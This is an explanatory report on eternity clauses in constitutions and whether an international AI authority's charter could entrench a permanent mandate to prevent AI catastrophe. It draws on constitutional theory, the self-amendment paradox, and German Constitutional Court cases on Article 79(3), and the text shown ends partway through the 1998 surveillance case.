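# Unamendable constitutional clauses and a permanent core mandate for a global AI authority

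## What an unamendable clause is and why an AI authority might want one

An unamendable clause, also called an eternity clause, is a provision of a constitution that the constitution's own amendment procedure may not change. The best-known example is Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which bars any parliamentary majority from changing certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the federal structure. Legislators can amend the rest of the Basic Law and have done so dozens of times since 1949. In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, the constitutional scholar Roznai (2017) counts unamendable clauses in 53% of the constitutions enacted between 1989 and 2013.

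Suppose governments set up an international authority to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Its purpose would have to survive changes of government in every member state, but its detailed rules would need rewriting every year or two to keep up with the technology. Could its charter make that one duty permanent and leave everything else open to revision? Countries have a good deal of experience with such clauses in their constitutions, but a charter among states is a different kind of document, so any lesson from that experience needs to be justified before it is applied to the charter.

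### Three degrees of rigidity

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or forbidding change altogether. Nearly every country entrenches its constitution to some degree. Britain is an exception, because Parliament can alter any constitutional rule with the same simple majority it needs for an ordinary law.

The mildest degree is ordinary rigidity, where the general procedure for amending the constitution is stricter than the procedure for passing a law. An amendment to the Australian constitution, for instance, must be approved in a referendum by a majority of voters nationwide and by a majority in most of the states.

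A constitution may also set a higher amendment threshold for selected parts. Most amendments to Canada's constitution need the consent of seven of the ten provinces, together holding at least half the population. Abolishing the monarchy or changing the composition of the Supreme Court requires the consent of all ten. A tiered charter likewise sets different thresholds for different parts, with the highest for the most basic.

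Some clauses cannot be amended at all. Article 89 of the French constitution states that the republican form of government "shall not be the object of any amendment", so France cannot restore the monarchy by amendment even if every legislator and voter wants to. Canada, by contrast, can lawfully become a republic if the federal parliament and all ten provinces agree.

That difference is clear in law but much less so in practice. In an organisation with more than a hundred member states, a unanimity rule would come close to a ban, since any one government could block the change. Even a ban can fail to prevent change, because all of these devices protect a clause's wording, and its effect can change while the wording stays the same. Lawyers call this informal amendment, which happens when a court reads the text differently or officials stop acting on it. Roznai notes that a new interpretation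 often changes a constitution more than a formal amendment does. So if an AI authority's charter forbade any change to its mandate, the mandate could still have a different effect decades later.

### Who may override the text

Whether a constitution can make a clause unamendable is an old question. If the power to amend the constitution is the highest legal power in the country, nothing seems able to limit it. Lawyers also ordinarily hold that when two rules of equal rank conflict, the later one prevails, so an amendment should override the older clause that forbade it. For these reasons, critics have dismissed such clauses as empty phrases.

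The usual answer is that the two rules do not have equal rank. It draws on a distinction that Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution, made famous. Constituent power is the authority to make a new constitution. Theorists usually ascribe it to the people, and it does not derive from the old constitution. Parliaments, governments and courts hold only the powers that a constitution gives them. The amending power, which is the authority to change a constitution by the procedure it lays down, does not fit neatly into either category, because whoever holds it can rewrite the constitution but has that authority only under the constitution itself.

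Roznai resolves the awkwardness by treating the amending power as a delegated one. The people, as principal, give it to an agent, usually a legislature, on set terms, much as an owner entrusts property to a trustee. If one of those terms is "never abolish the republic", a legislature that votes to abolish it exceeds its power, and the founding rule prevails over the amendment despite being older. The clause binds only the agent, so a people that wants a monarchy may still make a new constitution that establishes one.

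According to Roznai, the French constitution of 1791 ruled out amendments for ten years. The monarchy it regulated fell in August 1792, and within weeks a new assembly was meeting to write a different constitution.

The delegation theory gives a clear reason why a legislature should not erase the limits on its own authority, but it relies on a founding act by the people, and real foundings do not always fit that description. Roznai lists Germany and Japan after 1945 among the countries whose constitutions came about through international efforts or outside pressure. Germany's eternity clause, the most famous one, therefore belongs to a constitution with a doubtful claim to popular authorship. Roznai also accepts that the people need representatives to exercise constituent power, so others speak for them at the founding as well as later.

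Somebody also has to police the agent, and in India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil, judges can do this by striking down amendments. *The inconsistencies of the doctrine of unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (2025) raises a fundamental objection to this practice. It argues that judges may overrule legislatures because the public can always respond by amending the constitution, and that judges who can also void amendments control the conditions of their own legitimacy. An AI authority whose own tribunal had the final say on what a permanent mandate meant would invite the same objection, and the tribunal would have no electorate behind it.

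Roznai's theory implies that a permanent clause in an AI charter has to be there from the start. In 1861 the United States Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred Congress from interfering with slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Some scholars have argued that it could never have been repealed once in force. Roznai disagrees because, in his view, the amending power cannot bind itself, so a later amendment can remove whatever an earlier one added. If he is right, member states would achieve very little by adding a permanent mandate to an AI authority's charter ten years after founding it.

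The clause must also protect itself. A section of New Zealand's Electoral Act lets Parliament change the voting age, among other things, only by a three-quarters vote of the House or a referendum. The section does not cover itself, so a government with a simple majority could repeal it and then change the voting age. Repealing the clause that forbids a change and then making the change is called a two-step amendment. Roznai thinks courts should refuse to allow this against an unamendable clause, whether or not the clause mentions itself, but he adds that a clever drafter would not leave the matter to the courts.

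The theory is harder to apply internationally because a treaty has no single people behind it. The governments that sign the charter are more or less the ones that will later sit in the assembly that amends it, so principal and agent are nearly the same. The two powers can still be told apart by what they do. A two-thirds vote under the charter's amendment article would exercise the amending power, while a new treaty by which all the members replaced the charter would look like constituent power. But a nation usually exercises constituent power in a crisis or a revolution, whereas governments that all agree need only sign another treaty. An unamendable mandate might hold quite well against a majority of its members, but it is hard to see what it could do against all of them together.

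### What an AI authority would be

In this report, an AI authority is an international body with binding powers over the development and use of advanced AI. No such authority exists, but there are other international bodies concerned with AI. The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts, who began a three-year term in February 2026, and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started that July with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*.

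No global AI authority exists yet, and states are a long way from agreeing on a permanent charter for one. In September 2026 leaders and ministers from twenty countries, along with the president of the European Commission, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds of capability. Those functions fall well short of binding power, and The Indian Express' column *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* pointed out that the United States, China and India did not sign. States also disagree about who should host the discussion. Two months after the call, a UN committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss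 non-military uses of AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the United States and the European Union both objected to it.

If they ever did agree, the charter would contain three very different kinds of material. The core mandate is the authority's duty to prevent AI catastrophe. Powers are what the authority may do to states and companies, such as inspecting data centres, licensing the training of large models, or imposing sanctions on those who refuse. Policies are its choices about how to use those powers, such as how much computing power a developer may use before needing a licence, or which kinds of system to ban.

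Specific policies are the part of a charter that goes out of date fastest. For example, a charter might require a licence for any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. If engineers then find a way to reach the same capability with a tenth of that computation, dangerous models will fall below the threshold even though the text hasn't changed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty with commentary, anticipates this problem. It describes its numerical thresholds as guesses that need further study, and suggests that such details might sit outside the agreement. It cites as precedent the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which left each country to settle the specifics of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

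There is a decent case for keeping numbers out of any permanent clause, but powers are a harder problem. If a later majority can abolish inspections, the authority would be left with a permanent duty to prevent catastrophe and no means of carrying it out. Yet nobody can correct a power that the founders make permanent, and an inspection method that suits large data centres may be useless against whatever replaces them. The proposal to make the mandate permanent and leave everything else amendable sounds tidy mainly because it doesn't specify how much power the mandate includes.

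### The dilemma

The case for a permanent mandate starts with the risk that people will forget why the authority is needed. If it prevents catastrophes, people see only the delayed products, intrusive inspections and banned research. After twenty quiet years, a government can sincerely say that the danger was overblown, and a mandate that members can repeal may lapse because it worked. The philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom have both argued that protection against the gravest risks has to last. Even a brief lapse could lead to catastrophe if somebody builds the system that the authority existed to prevent.

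On the other hand, a mandate that nobody can repeal may outlive its reasons. Researchers might find a way to build very capable AI that is dependably safe, or the real danger might turn out to be one the founders never considered. The authority would still keep its inspectors and its budget. The mandate might also shelter abuse, because officials could stretch "preventing catastrophe" to cover suppressing a commercial rival, censoring inconvenient research, or keeping themselves in office. People have sometimes used entrenchment to protect things they feared losing but ought to have lost. The Corwin Amendment was a failed attempt to do this, and the United States Constitution itself shielded the import of slaves from any amendment until 1808.

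Writers on the long-term future discuss the same tension under the name of lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a lock-in as an event, such as human extinction, after which some important feature of the long-term future is much less uncertain than before. The essay is about how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could make institutions extremely stable. They write that a very stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could itself be an existential risk, but that some kinds of stability may be crucial if liberal democracy, for instance, is to survive in the long run.

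Entrenchment makes a legal text hard to amend, but it doesn't necessarily cause lock-in, where a state of the world becomes hard or impossible to reverse. The French constitution of 1791 was heavily entrenched but locked nothing in. Lock-in can also happen without any legal clause, as it would with extinction. An unamendable mandate would lock in an AI authority's purpose only if states kept obeying it or were made to.

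Stability can also have deliberate exceptions. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution whose values could change only through the decisions of certain people. A charter could aim for the same thing by preventing ordinary majorities from changing its mandate while leaving one narrow way to amend it. The members could then correct a mandate that had gone wrong, but they could also drop a sound one. Whether the founders should worry more about keeping a bad mandate or losing a good one depends partly on which mistake is easier to undo. States can re-enact a mandate they repealed too early if nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime, but they can escape one they should have repealed only if the authority has not grown strong enough to stop them.

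## Arguments for and against binding future decision-makers

### Ulysses and his crew

Somebody who expects to choose badly later can act now to make the bad choice difficult or impossible. Philosophers call this precommitment. In the twelfth book of the *Odyssey*, for example, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He tells them to ignore him if he begs for release, and when he does, they tie him tighter.

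Many writers have seen constitutions as a way for a country to bind itself in advance. A country that knows it may panic in wartime can adopt a rule in peacetime that protects elections from emergency decrees. Similarly, governments that expect their resolve to weaken under commercial pressure, or in a race with a rival, could make an AI authority's mandate permanent beforehand.

The social theorist Jon Elster did much to make Ulysses the standard example of self-binding. His *Ulysses Revisited*, the first part of a book on constraints, says that people try to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and the inconsistency that makes someone plan every year to start saving the next. They do so by removing an option, penalizing it, delaying it, or keeping themselves unaware of it. An unamendable mandate removes the option of repeal. Requiring members to vote for repeal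 twice, several years apart, only delays it, but that may be enough to protect against some of these weaknesses.

The political version of the idea is old. *Ulysses Unbound*, the book's second part, quotes Spinoza, who pointed out that Persian kings were worshipped as gods yet had no power to repeal established laws. His evidence was the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, an awkward choice because the chapter shows the harm an unchangeable law can do. King Darius's officials talk him into signing a decree designed to trap Daniel. Darius spends the rest of the day looking for a way out, but the law of the Medes and Persians cannot be changed. He has Daniel thrown to the lions, and Daniel survives only by a miracle.

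Elster came to doubt that a polity binding itself resembles a person doing so, and *Ulysses Unbound* gives a chapter to the "disanalogies". One is that Ulysses binds himself, whereas the people who write a constitution mostly bind others, such as a minority, a rival party or the next generation. Another is that Ulysses has a crew to keep him tied, while a society has nobody outside it to enforce its restraints and so keeps the power to dismantle them.

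Both doubts apply to an AI charter. A government that leads the world in AI might champion permanent limits on development because they would keep its competitors behind, and it would no doubt present them as prudent. The second doubt concerns enforcement. Any one country could rely on the authority to hold it to its commitments, but no higher body could hold all the member states to the charter or stop them from replacing it with a new treaty.

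Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an article that shares Elster's title, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is easy in the story because the goddess Circe has explained in advance what the Sirens do. A later assembly that wants to repeal an AI mandate might be tempted by easy profits, or it might have learned something the founders didn't know. People will disagree about which, and the founders won't be there to ask. The crew also untied Ulysses once the ship was out of earshot, so the story supports a long temporary clause better than a permanent one.

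The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional constraints with an argument that depends less on the image of Ulysses tied to the mast. His essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* opens with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Holmes thought that some constraints make choice possible. A parliament with settled voting rules can make decisions, much as two people can play chess because neither may move a rook diagonally. He also saw that restricting one generation can protect another. If the first generation writes a constitution that forbids slavery, it may stop the second from selling the third into slavery.

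### The dead hand

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he used mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months. He rounded this up to nineteen years and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. He anticipated the reply that the living can always repeal what they dislike, but thought this inadequate because factions and bribery often obstruct repeal. His objection applies more strongly to an unamendable clause, which cannot be repealed at all.

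Madison answered that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, that expiring laws would bring confusion, and that people tacitly consent to the laws they leave standing. Thomas Paine made a similar point about consent in *Rights of Man*, while attacking Edmund Burke's claim that the English Parliament of 1688 had bound the nation for ever. Paine argued that old laws keep their force because the living could repeal them and choose not to. This is a sensible account of ordinary legislation, but it does not justify a clause that nobody is allowed to repeal. If the members of an AI authority leave such a clause alone for fifty years, that is not evidence that they agree with it.

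The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to the comparison with Ulysses on different grounds. Ulysses knows that his later wish to steer towards the Sirens will be a kind of madness, whereas citizens who disagree about rights are usually sane, and a majority that changes its mind may have been persuaded by a good argument. Waldron imagines a woman torn between two religious views who settles on one, locks up the books that support the other, and gives a friend the keys. Later she has new doubts and asks for the keys back. It is far from obvious that the friend respects her by refusing. On this view, a ban on amendment often lets one side of an honest disagreement make sure that it cannot lose later.

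Melissa Schwartzberg, a political theorist, argues that lawmakers are fallible, so a democracy needs to be able to correct its laws. She regards that ability as one of the main things that make it a democracy. She also argues that entrenchment tends to shift change to the courts instead of preventing it. When legislators cannot alter a text, people who want change turn to judges, who alter its meaning with little say from voters.

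The argument from error is unusually strong against an AI mandate because an experiment might well refute a founder's belief about which systems are dangerous, whereas no experiment will refute a principle like human dignity. The argument is strongest against specific provisions, such as a ban on a particular training method. A duty simply to "prevent catastrophe" is much harder to prove wrong because it contains hardly any claims about the world. But drafters who make the permanent clause vaguer to avoid entrenching a mistake also give more power to whoever interprets it.

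In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber (1990) agrees that one generation should not bind its successors irrevocably, but adds that ignoring an entrenchment clause the people ratified is arguably just as undemocratic.

### Extinction and the power to choose

Defenders of a permanent mandate have a good reply to Jefferson. His objection depends on each generation's right to govern itself, and extinction would end that right for every later generation. If the living may not rule their successors, they can hardly be entitled to prevent those successors from existing. Holmes makes a similar argument, with lower stakes, that one generation may bind the next to protect a third.

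The jurist H.L.A. Hart distinguished two kinds of parliament with unlimited power. A continuing parliament can make any law at any time except one that would limit its successors. A self-embracing parliament can make any law, including one that permanently gives away its own power. Jefferson's principle requires the continuing kind, because he wanted every generation to have the same freedom. The principle therefore already contains a permanent limit, that nobody may take away the freedom of those who come later. Suber finds the same logic in John Stuart Mill's remark that "it is not freedom to be allowed to alienate" one's freedom.

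That reply supports a rule against causing extinction. A rule against repealing the mandate needs further justification, because repeal doesn't kill anyone by itself. It changes the odds of extinction, perhaps by a lot or perhaps hardly at all, and every generation takes some risks on behalf of its descendants. A later assembly might even vote for repeal because it thinks the authority itself has become the main danger. The reply therefore supports permanence only to the extent that repeal would make people more likely to lose their future, which reasoning about generations can't establish.

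The argument extends beyond extinction to some outcomes in which people survive. If AI systems took irreversible control of the world, or if a small group used them to set up a dictatorship that nobody could remove, later generations would be unable to decide anything important. For the purposes of this argument, they would be no better off than if the founders had ruled them for ever.

One argument for an unamendable mandate is that it could prevent disasters that would permanently end people's power to choose their own laws. An AI-assisted attack that killed a hundred million people would be one of the worst events in history, but the survivors would still have parliaments and could still amend their laws. The reasons to prevent such an attack are overwhelming, but legislatures weigh reasons of that kind every day, so they give no special ground for taking the question away from legislatures.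 The victims would lose their power to choose, but so does every murder victim, and nobody proposes to make the homicide statutes unamendable. The argument does apply to the extent that the attack might set off a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, though it is weaker the less likely that collapse is.

The argument about extinction applies even less to mass unemployment or a financial crash caused by AI. A charter that defined "AI catastrophe" broadly enough to include such events would use that argument to justify protecting much ordinary policy from amendment.

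The argument for a permanent duty to stop anyone from ending other people's power to choose equally supports permanent limits on the authority that holds this duty. An organisation with a monopoly on advanced AI and leaders whom no one can remove could end that power itself.

### What may be permanent, and for how long

Defenders of entrenchment usually point to how a constitution was made. The founders reached a broad consensus, or the people approved the text, so it deserves more respect than a law passed by a narrow majority. On another view, this is not enough, because support can shrink until only a minority still wants the rule, and it isn't clear why a larger past consensus should override today's majority. Legitimacy then has to depend on what the founders entrench. Free elections, free speech and equal citizenship are good candidates, because without them the minority has no obligation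 to accept the majority's decisions. A federal structure may be an excellent idea, but it is a poor candidate for permanence, since reasonable people can organise a free country in other ways.

Chile's old electoral system shows the risk of founders entrenching a bad rule. Rules inherited from the Pinochet dictatorship gave each district two seats, and a list had to win twice as many votes as its nearest rival to take both. Changing these rules required four-sevenths of both chambers, so the right, which benefited from them, could block reform until 2015.

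A narrow duty to prevent extinction or permanent loss of human control does fairly well by that test, because democratic procedure needs people who can govern themselves, even though the duty is not itself a rule of procedure. A permanent licensing threshold or a permanent list of banned systems does badly. The test gives little guidance on cases in between, such as a permanent power of inspection, since people who agree on the duty can reasonably disagree about the means.

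Richard Albert, who studies constitutional amendment, accepts that entrenchment is useful for showing what a country values most but rejects absolute bans. In his image, constitutions put citizens in handcuffs, and an unamendable clause throws away the key. His alternative is a device he calls the entrenchment simulator, and it has three parts:

- **Induction.** For a set period after the founding, nobody may amend the protected provision, even unanimously. Existing constitutions with temporary bans usually set them at five to ten years. Albert thinks that about a generation would give new values time to take root.
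- **Rank.** After that, the provision can be amended, but its threshold depends on its importance. For the highest rank he suggests three-quarters of both houses of the national legislature, three-quarters of the regional legislatures, and three-quarters of the voters in a referendum.
- **Sequential approval.** Citizens must approve the change by a supermajority twice, for instance with five years between the votes, so that elections can take place in the meantime.

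A tiered charter for an AI authority could easily copy the second and third parts. Members reacting rashly to a recession or a quarrel with a rival would have five years to reconsider. The delay would help much less if governments gradually forgot why they had agreed to the charter. If twenty years without incident have convinced them that the danger was imaginary, five more will probably make them more confident.

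The first part seems to fit an AI authority badly. Albert designed induction for new and unfamiliar values, which need protection until people get used to them. An AI authority would presumably be founded just after a scare, so support for its mandate would be strongest at the start, and the ban would expire about when memories of the scare began to fade. The ban would also prevent members from correcting a badly written mandate during the years when engineers were learning fastest about what makes AI dangerous.

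If an assembly is too divided to meet a high amendment threshold, the threshold can amount to a ban on amendment that nobody voted for. Albert (2023) argues in *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* that Americans currently cannot amend their constitution, although its text permits it. He blames the number of separate bodies that must agree, extreme polarisation, reverence for the document, lack of practice, and the habit of seeking change through the courts instead. He expects amendment to become possible again, as it has before.

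How hard a threshold is to meet also depends on what it protects. Suber imagines two clauses that voters can repeal only by an 80% majority, one permitting slavery and one guaranteeing freedom of religion. Voters would soon repeal the first, while the second would in practice be permanent. An AI mandate might at first be almost as hard to repeal as the guarantee of religious freedom, but become much easier to repeal after enough decades without incident.

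### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

All of this assumes that a permanent clause makes logical sense, and a well-known puzzle suggests that it might not. The Danish jurist Alf Ross set it out most fully in 1969, and it concerns the rule that tells people how to amend a constitution. Suppose members of an organisation can change its charter by a two-thirds vote, and they use that rule to raise the threshold to three-quarters. Ross treated a legal change as a logical deduction, which here would run as follows:

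1. A two-thirds vote is necessary and sufficient to amend the charter.
2. Two-thirds of the members have voted that a three-quarters vote shall be necessary and sufficient.
3. Therefore, a three-quarters vote is necessary and sufficient to amend the charter.

The third line contradicts the first. If 70% of members vote for a further amendment, it passes under the first line and fails under the third. But a valid deduction from consistent premises cannot have a conclusion that contradicts any of them. So the deduction fails, and if legal validity depends on such deductions, no amendment rule can be used to replace itself.

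Most people first respond that the two rules can't conflict because they are never in force at the same time. The old one applies until the vote and the new one afterwards. Ross's answer, as Suber presents it, is that the deduction is supposed to show how the new rule gets its authority from the old one, so both rules have to appear in the same piece of reasoning, whatever their dates. Other philosophers also took the puzzle seriously enough to reply, among them Joseph Raz and Norbert Hoerster in 1972.

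Ross knew that countries do change their amendment rules. He explained this by supposing that behind every constitution lies a hidden rule requiring people to obey the authority set up by the amendment rule until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. Since the hidden rule never changes, it never has to amend itself. Suber calls this solution "comical and unscientific". A logician's need for such a rule is not evidence that any legal system has one, and no court or parliament ever adopted it. Suber also counted 47 American states that had amended their own amendment clauses, and he found no court that had struck down any of these changes as contradictory.

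Hart replies that legislators who pass a law are performing an act, not drawing a conclusion from premises. Whether the result is law depends on whether judges, officials and the public treat it as law. Suber develops this into an "acceptance model" and compares a constitution to a contract. Two people can sign a contract with a clause that forbids revoking it, and later agree to cancel it. This involves no paradox, because the contract's authority came from their agreement. The comparison suits an AI charter created by treaty even better than it suits a constitution, since a treaty is itself an agreement between parties.

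This rescues self-amendment, but if acceptance can make a contradictory amendment valid, it can also validate the repeal of a clause that forbids its own repeal. Suber says directly that logic would not prevent the people from repealing such a clause if they wanted to. He grants that the law might prevent it on other grounds, and that the clause's wording would influence what people are willing to accept.

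Permanent clauses raise a related puzzle, because members' power to amend their charter is limited whether or not they can add such a clause. If they can, they will be unable to repeal it afterwards, and if they cannot, there is already something they have no power to enact. The same problem arises when we ask whether a god who can do anything can make a stone too heavy for him to lift. The puzzle is less troubling for a drafter than it sounds, because an amending power does not have to be unlimited. Founders can choose which limit they want, and Hart's two kinds of power correspond to the two choices.

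Ross's logic also rules out adding a permanent clause by amendment, as the Corwin Amendment proposed to do. Members who did so would be using the amending power to reduce the amending power, which is the self-amendment he thought impossible. A permanent clause in the original text avoids this problem because it amends nothing. Roznai reaches much the same conclusion from his theory of delegated power. Anyone who wants an AI authority's mandate to be permanent therefore has two independent reasons to include the clause at the founding.

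### A charter in three lines

The puzzle about self-amendment may never trouble a working lawyer, but a simpler weakness should. Imagine that the founders of an AI authority adopt this charter:

> Article 1. The Authority shall prevent AI catastrophe.
>
> Article 2. No amendment may change Article 1.
>
> Article 3. The members may amend this charter by a two-thirds vote.

Two-thirds of the members want to abolish the duty in Article 1, but Article 2 forbids them to delete it. Article 2 protects only Article 1, and Article 3 lets them amend the rest of the charter. They therefore vote to delete Article 2 first, and then Article 1. Each vote complies with the charter as it stands at the time. This two-step amendment would work even if Article 2 contained the word "forever".

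Roznai (2014) reports that most of the world's unamendable provisions do not protect themselves from amendment, and that in practice they can be amended. Portugal's legislators, for instance, changed their constitution's list of unamendable subjects. The United States Constitution guarantees each state equal representation in the Senate unless the state consents to lose it, but does not expressly forbid amending the guarantee itself. Suber assumes that the ordinary amendment procedure could remove such a clause, though he accepts that one could read it as protecting itself by implication.

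New Mexico came close to testing the point. One section of its constitution allowed changes to the amendment procedure only through a special convention, but that requirement did not apply to changing the section itself. Suber recounts that in 1970 the state's Attorney General advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal the section. Repeal attempts in 1965, 1970 and 1971 all failed. An Attorney General's opinion is much weaker authority than a court ruling, but the episode suggests that a legal gap of this kind is of limited use to people who lack the votes for repeal.

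The obvious fix is to rewrite Article 2 as "No amendment may change Article 1 or this article". Ross would have objected to this too, because he thought that sentences about themselves were meaningless. If you try to find out what such a sentence refers to, you only get back to the sentence itself. Hart answered that a clause which protects other provisions as well as itself has plenty of definite content, and Suber thinks Hart was clearly right. The rewritten Article 2 is intelligible, and the first of the two votes now violates the charter.

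Members could still try to get around Article 2 by amending Article 3 to let a two-thirds vote change "any article, notwithstanding Article 2". This would leave the words of Articles 1 and 2 intact but claim the power to change both. A tribunal would then have to decide whether the new rule prevails because it is newer or the old one prevails because the founders made it unamendable. A careful drafter would settle this in advance by extending Article 2 to prohibit any amendment that gives anyone the power to change Articles 1 or 2. Making all of Article 3 unamendable would also work, but then members could never adjust the voting rule for anything else.

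Self-protection can be worth having, as two cases Suber describes show. In New South Wales, the law required a referendum to abolish the upper house of parliament, and another to remove that requirement. When parliament tried to do without a referendum around 1930, the courts stopped it. In South Africa, one clause protected the voting rights of non-white people in the Cape, and a second clause protected both the first and itself. Changing either required a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. The government tried to use simple majorities instead, and when the Supreme Court refused to allow this in 1952, the government packed parliament until it had the two-thirds it needed.

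Both of those clauses set a difficult procedure for amendment. If they had banned amendment completely, packing would not have produced a lawful repeal. But members of an AI authority who couldn't repeal Article 1 could pack the tribunal that interprets it. They could also add an Article 4 that defines "catastrophe" as an event that kills half of humanity, or cut the inspection budget to nothing. None of this would change the words of Articles 1 and 2. Self-protection closes one route to repeal. It is easy to include and would be careless to omit, but the drafter still has to deal with the other routes one by one.

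Argument alone can show that a permanent clause is coherent, and can make a fair case that a narrow one, aimed at preventing extinction or the permanent loss of human control, is permissible. But it cannot show that the clause would work, because that depends on what governments, judges and officials do when they want to break it. For example, John Locke helped write a constitution for the colony of Carolina that, as Albert notes, was to be its "sacred and unalterable form and rule of government" for ever, but the colony's owners issued a revised version the following year.

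## Germany's Article 79(3) in the courts

### What the clause protects

To amend the Basic Law, legislators need two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the governments of Germany's states, the Länder, sit. Article 79(3) sets limits that even those majorities may not cross. It rules out any amendment affecting:

- the division of the Federation into Länder;
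- the participation of the Länder, in principle, in making federal laws;
- the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20.

Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable, commits Germany to human rights, and makes the basic rights binding on legislators, officials and judges. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state and derives all state authority from the people. It also binds legislators to the constitution, and officials and judges to law and justice.

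Article 79(3) protects the principles in "Articles 1 and 20", which readers often mistake for "Articles 1 to 20". The articles in between guarantee freedom of speech, property and the privacy of the home, among other rights, and the clause protects them only so far as dignity or another listed principle depends on them. It doesn't protect any particular Land either. Germany remained a federation when three south-western Länder merged into Baden-Württemberg in 1952.

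Article 79(3) also does not list itself among the provisions it protects, so it seems possible to repeal it first and then abolish federalism. Most German lawyers think that the clause protects itself by implication, and no government has tested this by trying to repeal it.

### A response to 1933

The Weimar constitution of 1919 let a two-thirds majority change any part of it. On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag used that procedure to pass the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The police had arrested many Communist deputies and driven others into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers crowded the building during the vote. The vote was hardly free, but because it followed the amendment procedure, judges and civil servants could tell themselves that the new regime was lawful.

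The liberal politician Thomas Dehler was one of the 65 delegates who drafted the Basic Law in 1948 and 1949. He thought that an unamendable clause could not stop a revolution, but that it could deny a dictatorship the appearance of legality. A civil servant who received orders from such a government would at least know that it had taken power illegally.

Donald Kommers's *The Basic Law* (2000), an assessment of the constitution's first fifty years, points out that Article 79(3) looked odd at the time. The drafters called their text a "basic law" because they expected a reunited Germany to replace it with a proper constitution, yet they wrote permanent principles into it.

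Dehler's aim would suit an AI authority. If a powerful government decided to build a forbidden system, an unamendable clause could force it to break the charter openly, though the clause could not be expected to stop it. Under a repealable mandate, the government could instead gather votes for an amendment that made the project look respectable.

### The wiretapping case of 1970

Article 79(3) doesn't say who should enforce it. The Federal Constitutional Court took on the task in the 1950s. Its first big test came later, in a dispute about telephone tapping.

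After the war the occupying powers monitored mail and telephones in Germany. They temporarily kept this right when the occupation ended in 1955, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), a later stage of the same dispute. In 1968 the Bundestag brought this surveillance under German law by amending Article 10, which guarantees the privacy of mail and telephone calls. Under the new wording, if the surveillance protected the democratic order or the security of the state, a statute could allow the authorities never to tell the people they had monitored, who then wouldn't know to complain. The statute could also replace the courts with a review body appointed by parliament, so that even people who suspected a wiretap could no longer go to a judge.

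The government of the Land of Hesse, several lawyers and a judge from Mannheim challenged the amendment. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 15 December 1970, Hesse argued that the amendment violated human dignity, the separation of powers, and the principle that people must always have legal protection against the state.

The Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. According to *Freeing Constitutional Identity from Unamendability* (Scholtes, 2025), the majority read the clause much as Dehler had, as a way to keep would-be dictators from passing off their takeover as a lawful amendment. The majority therefore held that legislators may use an amendment for the "internal modification" of a principle but not for its "fundamental abandonment". Secret surveillance of suspected enemies of the constitution, checked by a parliamentary body, counted as a modification.

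The majority did read into the amendment a condition that the authorities inform people of the surveillance afterwards, once this could no longer endanger its purpose. The accompanying statute ruled out notification even then, so the majority declared that part of it void, as *Klass and Others v. Germany* records.

Three judges dissented. According to the weekly newspaper Jungle World, they were the first to use a new right to publish separate opinions, and one of them, Fabian von Schlabrendorff, was among the few survivors of the plot to kill Hitler in July 1944. Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) objected to the majority's method. Judges often save an ambiguous statute by choosing the reading that fits the constitution. But this case was about whether an amendment was valid, so the dissenters argued that the court first had to establish what the amendment meant. They found that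 its wording clearly allowed officials never to tell the people concerned. They thought the majority had misread the text to save it, and they would have declared the amendment void.

The dissenters seem to have the stronger textual argument. Article 79(3) forbids amendments "affecting" the principles, and an amendment can affect a principle without abandoning it. But if every effect counted, legislators could hardly reform policing, the courts or the powers of the Länder, since nearly any change would affect the rule of law or federalism somehow.

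The majority's test has the opposite weakness, because a parliament could dismantle a principle through a series of modifications, none of which amounts to abandoning it. The members of an AI authority might first require a month's notice before inspections, then exempt military laboratories, and then let each state choose its own inspectors. A tribunal that asked each time whether the members had abandoned the duty to prevent catastrophe would probably uphold all three changes.

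### Microphones in the home

The second surveillance case gave the clause more force, although the amendment again survived. In 1998 legislators amended Article 13, which protects the home, so that the police could plant microphones in suspects' homes. The police could do this only if specific facts pointed to a particularly serious crime, there was no other reasonable way to get the evidence, and three judges had issued a time-limited order. The challengers included Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who had resigned as justice minister over the plan.

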